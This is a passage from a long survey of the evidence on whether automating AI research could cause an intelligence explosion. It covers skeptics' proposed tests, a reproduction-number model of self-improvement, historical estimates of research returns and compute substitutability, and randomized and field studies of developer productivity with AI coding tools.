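This implies a test of the scenario's first step. If a laboratory hands nearly all of its engineering to AI and its research goes much less than five times faster, the later steps should take longer than the scenario assumes. Greenblatt himself expects research to go about three times faster. The scenario's multiplier includes the time experiments take, so a fivefold rise in coding output would not confirm that research is going five times faster.

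### What the skeptics want to see

Naam's figure of 5 to 10 is an estimate of how far today's loop falls short of the required strength, so measuring a loop at close to that strength would contradict him. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he wants better data.

Naam could still disagree with Cunningham and colleagues about whether a loop had passed, because they apply the same condition but put different numbers into it. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research productivity rises 9% per index point against a threshold of 15%, so the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs. Naam's gap implies between 0.1 and 0.2. A rise in measured uplift that closed the gap on Cunningham and colleagues' figures would leave most of Naam's open.

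Lambert expects laboratories to spend a falling share of their compute on research and a growing share on running models, and he named this shift as a sign that he was right. If a little more research compute produced extremely rapid progress, he argues, serving customers would be a much lower priority. He doesn't say how far the research share would have to fall, but mentions that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3. That example counts the final training run but not the experiments behind it.

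A more serious problem with this sign is that automated researchers run on inference compute, so a laboratory in the middle of a software explosion might also show a rising share of inference. The test works only if someone separates inference for customers from inference for the laboratory's own agents. Even then, a company might serve more customers to pay for its next round of chips.

In Interconnects, Lambert discounts steep gains on popular benchmarks because laboratories buy training data that looks almost identical to the tests. He writes that if laboratories had never seen the tests and scores still shot up, people should be much more optimistic about AI progress.

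His friction argument in the later Interconnects essay on lossy self-improvement implies another test. A laboratory could double the number of agents working on a problem and count how many distinct improvements reach the next model. If the count barely rose, his argument would have strong support.

Lambert also doubts that AI can find improvements without a score to guide it. While training the Tülu 3 models, he and his colleagues found that a small artificial dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, so his argument would be weaker if AI systems regularly made such finds. Greenblatt replied that AI 2027 already assumes AI systems that beat people at the whole job, including messy data work. They agree that this kind of work matters, but differ over how long AI will take to master it and how much research will speed up before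 then.

Ho and Whitfill say they would think an explosion less likely if most software improvement turned out to come from better data. They also say compute might be less of a bottleneck than people think if algorithms that work in small training runs usually carried over to large ones.

Another skeptical argument is that general ability has to come from contact with the outside world, which a laboratory cannot supply by improving its own algorithms. In Lambert's version, the AI systems that have gone furthest beyond people, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that contained their whole problem, and most real work has no such environment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even if algorithms improve faster and faster, broad ability accelerates only if each gain in algorithms keeps adding enough to it.

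They expect AI to help more with algorithms whose results are easy to check, such as those that make models run more efficiently, than with new model architectures, and they want someone to document which kinds of algorithms benefit most. The implied test is whether progress on work that is hard to check keeps up with progress on AI research. If it did not, proponents could point to an explosion in algorithmic efficiency while skeptics pointed to ordinary progress nearly everywhere else.

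### Telling amplification from ordinary fast progress

Most of these tests look at speed, which is an unreliable guide to whether a loop amplifies itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes measuring the loop directly with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ is the part of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment into the next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Each gain produces a larger one when R_AI is above 1, and the gains shrink toward zero when it is below 1.

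Suppose an improvement could raise later productivity by 8%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 5% harder. R_AI is then 0.8. If better testing preserved three-quarters of the gain, R_AI would rise to 1.2 and the loop would start to amplify, even though the AI was no smarter.

In the simplest version of the model, adding chips or researchers increases the gains and the difficulty together, so it can make progress fast without changing R_AI. Conversely, progress may look ordinary when R_AI has just passed 1, because an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI in each development cycle. With an R_AI of 1.2 and six-month cycles, that is at most 44% a year.

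In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, R_AI rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches broad human-level competence. In another, R_AI never reaches 1, but feedback still makes AI reach that competence more than two and a half years earlier. The scenarios use assumed parameters, which Burtsev says direct evidence does not yet constrain.

Burtsev's list of things to measure includes the causal effect of AI's research ability on later productivity, the fraction of gains that reaches successor models, the length of a development cycle, the growing difficulty of progress, and how much laboratories gain from one another. It leaves out the slope of any benchmark. Gains between laboratories matter because two laboratories could each have an R_AI of 0.7 and still amplify together if each gained another 0.4 from the other's advances, for a total of 1.1. Data from a single company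 could miss this effect.

Cycle length is also the natural test of Ord's argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which rules out growth towards infinity if each generation of models takes about as long to build as the last. But counting only the months between major training runs would overstate the length of the cycle because, as Davidson pointed out, laboratories can often improve prompting and scaffolding without retraining, and fine-tuning often takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

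### Experiments that would produce better evidence

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from theory and messy historical data, and that experiments would now add more. They want experimenters to control which algorithms and data go into a training run, to separate the contribution of each. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they would randomise compute budgets. They would also test whether methods that work in small runs still work in large ones.

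Proponents of these experiments acknowledge that only a company able to afford a frontier training run can check whether a method works at that scale, and that interpreting the results would still depend on imperfect models. Another objection is that the experiments don't test the abilities that would have to improve before AI could do the research, such as learning from less data and continuing to learn on the job.

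Cunningham and colleagues add a trial that would bear on their own threshold. It would measure the benefit of extra capability, for example by giving some researchers a better model than their colleagues have, whereas most people picture a trial that compares researchers with and without AI. If the better model scored four points higher on Epoch's index, a gain of 9% per point would mean about 41% more research done, while 15% per point would mean about 75% more. That difference would be much easier to detect than the 6% that separates rival views of compute when labour doubles. A short trial might still measure faster tasks rather than faster research.

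They would also like to see how AI systems perform on real problems in training language models, and what a laboratory gets for its money from people, agents and mixed teams.

### Where the two sides would accept the same evidence

Both sides have reason to accept repeated measurements of software efficiency that control for growing compute. They also have reason to accept trials that vary compute, since Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to his own view. Greenblatt, Naam, and Cunningham and colleagues all ask for better data but expect it to show different things.

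People who expect acceleration give more weight to benchmark trends and METR's time horizons. Lambert discounts them, and Naam titles one section of his essay "The Real World Looks Nothing Like METR or AI 2027". Davidson's sign based on AI abilities meets the same resistance unless the tasks come from real research. Lambert's own test, based on compute shares, matters mainly to him, because someone who expects a runaway only after full automation has no reason to expect laboratories to move compute towards research before then.

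A doubling of overall progress lies between these cases. Both sides could agree that it had happened but disagree about what caused it and whether it would continue.

In the table, "stated" marks a test that the person or company set out, and "inferred" marks one that follows from their argument.

| Observation | Would favour an explosion | Would favour the skeptics | Who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
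| Effort behind successive software doublings | Each takes less than twice the effort of the last | Each takes more than twice the effort | Davidson, 2023, stated |
| Pace of software progress as AI labour grows | Goes well past three times the old pace | Sticks at two or three times | Davidson, 2023, inferred |
| Pace of overall progress | Double the fastest extended rate without AI, plausibly because of automation | No doubling, or one that compute and hiring explain | Anthropic, 2026, stated |
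| Source of past gains in algorithms | Mostly researchers' labour | Mostly more chips | Greenblatt, stated |
| Research speed once AI does the engineering | About five times faster | Much less than that | AI Futures Project, 2025, inferred |
| Research productivity gained per index point | 15% or more | Well below 15% | Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, stated |
| Measured strength of the whole loop | Close to self-sustaining | 5 to 10 times too weak | Naam, 2026, inferred |
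| Share of compute that goes to research | Holds or rises | Falls as customers take more | Lambert, 2025, stated |
| Scores on tests that laboratories have not seen | Rise steeply | Rise slowly | Lambert, 2025, stated |
| Distinct improvements when a laboratory adds agents | Grow with the number of agents | Barely grow | Lambert, inferred |
| Methods found in small training runs | Usually work in large ones | Often fail in large ones | Ho and Whitfill, 2025, stated |
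| Work that is hard to check | Improves as fast as AI research does | Lags far behind | Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, inferred |
| Reproduction number across development cycles | Above 1 | Below 1 | Burtsev, 2026, stated |
| Time between generations of models | Shrinks rapidly towards zero | Levels off | Ord, 2026, inferred |

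## Estimates from past data of returns to research and the role of compute

People have been improving AI software for more than a decade. Records of how fast it improved and how much work went into it allow rough estimates of the returns to research before any laboratory automates its research.

If software has grown at a steady rate while effort rose, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In the simple model, that fixes the ratio of the two exponents:

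λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every eighteen months, the ratio of their growth rates is 1.5, which is the return to all research inputs together. Multiplying it by labour's weight, α, gives r for a fixed stock of chips. Much of the disagreement over the historical figures concerns the size of α and what should count as effort.

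### Estimates that count researchers

Most published values of r come from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and related work, which used the number of researchers in a field as a proxy for effort. Eth and Davidson collected the results in Forethought's paper on automated AI research and added their own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
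|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution. They consider vision the most relevant field because it is closest to frontier AI.

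They then adjust the estimate upwards. Vision researchers measured only the compute needed for training, so the estimate leaves out fine-tuning and scaffolding, which could up to double r. It also leaves out new capabilities, which could plausibly double it again. That gives a range of about 1 to 4. This range looks less high beside Davidson's earlier estimates of r, which were about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022.

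Eth and Davidson then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed compute. In the past, growing compute not only supported experiments but also made training possible at new scales, each with its own easy improvements. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not keep gaining new improvements of this kind.

Davidson has also set out how he got from the vision estimate to his middle value of 1.2:

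| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding | 4 |
| Allow for less growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| Remove gains that came from exploring new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for steeper diminishing returns by the time of automation | 1.2 |

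The doubling for capability and the hardware step have some data behind them, and the other steps are judgements. Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity suggested factors of 1.7 and 2.5 for the doubling, and the hardware step compares two measurements of progress in computer vision. Without the doubling, the estimate of r would be about 0.6, so the conclusion that r is above 1 depends on a conversion from efficiency to capability that nobody has measured well.

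### Counting compute as effort

A count of researchers or papers leaves out the chips the researchers used. Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters. They first counted papers, and their central estimates of r were above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its 90% interval was entirely above 1.

They then measured effort at OpenAI from late 2022, combining staff and compute. By their figures, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold. They weighted the two inputs by their shares of research spending, since a company that spends well will spend more on whichever input contributes more. They put compute's share at about two-thirds. The return to all inputs together is then a little under 1, and the return with compute held fixed is a third of that, about 0.3.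 The same adjustment also lowers their estimates based on paper counts to below 1.

If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research input, the combined return would have to be above 3 for software to accelerate on fixed chips. This threefold cut does not depend on how hard ideas are to find. Laboratories also use ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimated return.

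### Greenblatt's accounting

Greenblatt approached the same problem by dividing the credit for progress in language models between labour and hardware. He estimated that algorithms had been improving three- to fourfold a year while hardware grew about fourfold. The number of people working on the models roughly tripled each year, but he counted this as a doubling because their average quality had fallen. Allowing for duplicated work, he treated the doubling as equivalent to the same staff working 1.6 times faster.

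He then estimated the weight of compute from his own guesses and some poll answers. He judged that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly after adapting, which implies a weight of about 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour.

Greenblatt's first calculation found that doubling labour would multiply algorithmic progress by about 2.3, above the 2 required. A commenter pointed out that this result depended on the period over which growth was measured, and Greenblatt accepted the correction. Using the ratio of growth rates avoids the problem. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, dividing their growth rate by the weighted growth rate of the inputs gives a combined return of 1.5, and multiplying that by labour's weight of 0.6 gives an r of 0.9. If they improve fourfold a year, r is 0.99.

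The conversion from better algorithms to AI labour matters as much as the weights. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard could be worth one doubling of AI labour if the laboratory runs more copies, or more than one if it trains a smarter model. Greenblatt first assumed about one doubling, but came to think two was more likely after Davidson argued for it. The next table applies both assumptions to Greenblatt's growth rates, with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year.

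| Weight on compute | Source of the weight | r, one doubling of labour | r, two doublings of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.48 | 3 times slower with a tenth of the compute | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's share of spending | 0.4 | 0.8 |

All six results use the same history of staff, chips and software. Someone who accepts the two-thirds weight will expect progress to fizzle out under either assumption about capability, but for someone who accepts Greenblatt's 0.4, the answer depends on how much value they assign to smarter models. Greenblatt raised his probability that a software-only runaway is feasible from roughly 50% to about 60%, mainly because of Davidson's arguments about capability.

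Davidson argues that experiments near the size of the largest models have not become more numerous. If only those experiments count, growth in labour explains all past progress, and r on Greenblatt's figures rises to about 2.7. A skeptic who stresses large experiments therefore has to accept a high historical return to labour, and can object only that more labour will stop helping once it has grown far more than the number of experiments. That objection depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which all of these calculations assumed to be 1.

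### Estimating σ from what laboratories buy

Davidson's paper on compute for Forethought quotes writers at Epoch AI who said they knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, offered a first one, using a common method in economics. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants its research done cheaply will use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals how easily one replaces the other:

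ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with the longest series running from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. The best wage data came from the accounts of DeepMind (2014 to 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018). They estimated wages for other years and firms from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary made up 40% of total pay. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each firm was probably using.

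Whitfill and Wu's weakest measure was research compute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu estimated each firm's research compute as a third of its estimated training compute in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would mean experiments used nine times as much compute as training. Using the wrong ratio would change only the constant, not σ, if the true ratio stayed the same over the decade, but if it changed, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong.

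Their baseline version uses raw research compute. The alternative uses the number of experiments a firm could run near the scale of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. To estimate the alternative, they ran the same regression with training compute added as a control. They also repeated both versions on different samples and with different measures.

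| Version of the data | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

If σ is 2.58, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and an explosion requires only that λ be greater than β, which Epoch's earlier work found possible. The model does not allow a σ below zero, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows. Growth towards infinity would then require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, so that even a fixed human staff could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

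### Why one choice reverses the answer

Both versions start from the fact that laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff at the same wages while the price of compute falls to a tenth of its earlier level and its training runs and research compute both grow a hundredfold. Its spending on research compute then rises tenfold.

If we measure raw compute, the price fell tenfold and the laboratory bought a hundred times more, so σ is 2. If we instead count frontier experiments, each one became ten times more expensive because it needs a hundred times the compute. The laboratory still ran the same number of them, so σ is 0.

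So the estimate depends on whether an experiment of a fixed size stays useful as frontier models grow. Better algorithms don't settle this, because in the frontier version they reduce the compute needed for training runs and experiments in equal proportion. A constant ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't help either. An explosion would require AI researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating, or to make progress in ways that need few large runs. Josephson's finding that the most valuable algorithmic improvements took the most compute to validate supports the frontier version.

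Whitfill and Wu think the baseline has better data, but note that adding training compute should not have changed its result if raw compute were the right measure. This test is weaker than it sounds because they calculated research compute from training compute. The added control therefore contains the quantity they were trying to explain, and any error in it can change the estimate.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the baseline falls to 0.89 with the different measure of compute prices, just below the line of 1 between complements and substitutes. The estimate of 1.49 from the sample from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The frontier estimate assumes that research compute is a constant third of training compute, which implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.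 Yet these firms hired rapidly, which they would have had little reason to do if staff were useless without more experiments. Either the number of useful experiments grew or staff could partly make up for the lack of them. Whitfill and Wu warn that assuming a constant third could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

They treat the paper as a starting point and plan to run randomised trials. In 2026 both joined Cunningham and colleagues, who list the finding on substitutability as inconclusive. Tadepalli cites it as a reason to think experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour.

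### What past growth cannot reveal

Staff, compute and software all rose together over the period these estimates cover, and most of the variation in Whitfill and Wu's data comes from firms scaling up their training runs. When inputs grow together, many different estimates of each input's contribution fit the data equally well. To separate the contributions, researchers would need a period in which one input rose sharply while the other stayed flat, and the data, which cover four firms over eleven years, include no such period.

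The past data also come from a period when laboratories moved towards more compute per employee, whereas a software explosion would mean far more labour per chip. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so their data don't show what happens when labour becomes abundant. Even a precise estimate of σ from those years would apply to a different range of compute-to-labour ratios.

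Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, also argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual models let any amount of extra research effort speed up progress, even though some steps have to wait for others. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would still have to find, install and test each change in turn. He therefore adds to the models "parallelization technology", the tools that let many researchers divide up work and combine the results.

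If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual calculation holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion comes later. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation could raise the speed of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell's model therefore predicts no explosion on fixed inputs if software has grown more slowly than research inputs, but leaves the question open if software has grown faster. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents start duplicating one another's work.

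### Estimates made in 2026

The newest estimates of the return to research are still not clearly different from 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 1, and Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency. But the estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for all AI software. If effort triples each year, the return would be about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

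These estimates are close enough to the threshold that people on each side can find support in them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from preliminary evidence that a software-driven explosion is possible and calls for preparation at the highest levels of government. Cunningham and colleagues start from a return of 1 and think today's loop is probably too weak to cause an explosion.

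The dividing method may soon stop working. It holds only while software grows at a steady rate, and Cunningham and colleagues do not expect that to last if AI starts to drive its own improvement. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This surge in AI labour has no equivalent in the earlier data and suggests that research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues could not include it in their estimate because no laboratory has published how much of its research budget it spends running such agents.

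## Randomized trials and field studies of developers using AI tools

The historical estimates cover years in which AI did little of the research, so they cannot show how much AI tools raise a person's productivity. The most direct way to measure this is to randomly assign who may use the tools and compare the results. Several groups have run such trials on programmers, whose work overlaps with much of the work at an AI laboratory.

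The early trials found gains. Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a very basic web server and measured a 56% speed-up with AI. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task like those they do at work and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Those with an AI assistant that suggested code completions finished about 26% more tasks, though the standard error was about 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. All of these tools came before today's coding agents, which can write and test a whole change on their own.

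### METR's trial of early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks of their own choosing, which took about two hours each.

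For each task, the developer described the work and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Earlier field trials had counted lines of code or code submissions, which AI can increase even when developers don't get more done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the coin flip and measuring time.

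Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

Before starting the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overrated the tools by a factor of about 1.5. Their forecasts of how long each task would take matched the real times fairly well, so their mistake was about AI specifically. This is a reason to be careful with the self-reports that laboratories collect from their staff.

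Screen recordings suggest that the extra time with AI went to prompting, waiting and checking the AI's output. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the unreliability of the AI and the developers' own expertise. The slowdown was larger on tasks developers knew well.

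The trial tested whether early-2025 tools helped experts with small jobs in old, complicated code that they already understood and that had to meet strict standards. It did not test new projects, unfamiliar code or less experienced people, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains there. It did not test research either, because the developers already knew what they wanted to build. In preliminary work, METR also found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to these projects but left out documentation and tests. Researchers can often do without both in a script for a single experiment.

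### Why METR gave up on the follow-up

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on a total of more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), but warned readers in the same post not to rely on them.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed compared with no AI |
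|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both newer intervals include zero, so the data alone do not establish a speed-up. METR's main worry was about which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI.

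Suppose a developer submits ten tasks to a trial, each of which takes two hours by hand, and AI saves 18% of the time on them. The developer keeps a 20-hour job that AI would cut to two hours out of the trial. The trial records a saving of 18%, but the saving across all 40 hours of work is 54%. The true gain is probably between the two, because a developer who would never have done the 20-hour job by hand does not value it at 20 hours.

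Unfinished tasks probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, the rest make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran and then could not say how long the task had taken, but it is harder to tell how this affected the estimate.

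METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people who would otherwise have accepted the restriction. METR concludes that its figures are likely a lower bound and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less guarded and says the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models.

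*METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, objects to claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reweights tasks and developers to see what effects selection might have hidden. Its author deliberately chose values that favor high speed-ups and got a speed-up of about 20%. But reweighting cannot fully make up for tasks that nobody submitted.

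METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the restriction. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would give up the realism that made the original trial unusual. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce selective submission of tasks, but more people would refuse to take part, and METR would need more data to detect an effect.

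Trials that forbid AI lose the people and tasks that gain most from it, so they become less reliable as the tools improve and the gains grow. No randomised trial published later in 2026 appears to have solved this problem. The newer evidence comes from field studies, which observe people who chose whether to use AI.

### A company that asked for twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a field study of a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits and colleagues review and accept into the product. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

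The average active developer made 21.2 submissions a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change in their colleagues' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing in the following months as they used it more.

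This estimate is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Developers decided when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues. Productive people may also use AI more because they have more work to do. When He and colleagues compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, the average gain fell to between 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that these methods wrongly attribute part of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time instead of AI. They are confident about the direction of the effect but much less so about its size.

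He and colleagues also checked whether developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a change they could not distinguish from zero. This difference helps to explain the slowdown that METR found.

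The number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss slower kinds of damage. In a separate experiment with 151 participants, Borg (2025) found no significant difference between code written with AI and code written without it in how easily other developers could build on it.

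Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have to take the computing for such an increase in use from other work.

He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited AI use, had many new repositories and pushed hard for adoption.

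### From lines of code to released software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, using public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's internal usage records for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI use it privately. This matching cannot remove the effects of other changes in software between the two years, though the two groups showed no sign of diverging before adoption.

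Developers made about 40% more commits (small sets of saved changes) with tools that complete code as they type. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The combined effect of all three kinds of tool is smaller at later stages of production.

| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
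| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them; the data cannot distinguish between the two. Release counts can also miss progress, since a release with three times as many improvements still counts as one.

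Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but that only part of the gain reached the firms' output. For AI agents, they attribute the loss to code review, which took longer and required more revisions. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

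These figures are hard to compare because studies rarely measure the same thing. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, and a typical study used five. Many studies also guess who is using AI from traces in the code. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout, notes that such guesses miss some users and count some non-users as users, and that the resulting estimates range from no effect to 40% more merged pull requests.

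### What the shrinking gains imply for research

Research at an AI lab also goes through stages, from the first idea to the decision about what goes into the next model. By the logic of Amdahl's law, a gain mainly in coding should produce a smaller gain across the whole process, much as it does for software releases.

Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. That corresponds to a ρ of −3 in the formula for labour and compute, which is lower than any value skeptics have proposed for compute. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26%.

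But the scarce input in these studies is human effort, not the chips at issue in the dispute over compute. AI could remove the shortage of human effort by taking over the later stages of development, as it has begun to do with code review at the company He and colleagues studied. Gains that now barely reach the end of the process could then get there quickly. These studies are therefore mainly evidence about how fast progress speeds up before full automation, and they don't estimate r.

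The figures from Demirer and colleagues show how much the answer depends on which stage of the work is measured. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity per index point, and their own estimate covers 16 points. Spread over the same 16 points, lines of code would grow by nearly 20% a point, which is above the threshold, while commits would grow by about 7% and releases by under 2%. The comparison is rough because Demirer and colleagues cover a longer period, and adjusting for that would lower all three figures. Even so, a laboratory that judged its feedback loop by how much code its staff produce could conclude that the loop was sustaining itself when its output of finished research did not support that.

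Skeptics emphasise the slowdown and the small rise in releases. LeadDev's trade-press article *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) compares a 741% increase in code with a 20% increase in releases. Both figures are for agents that work alongside a developer. This evidence fits well with Narayanan's expectation that people will keep the hard-to-specify work between tasks.

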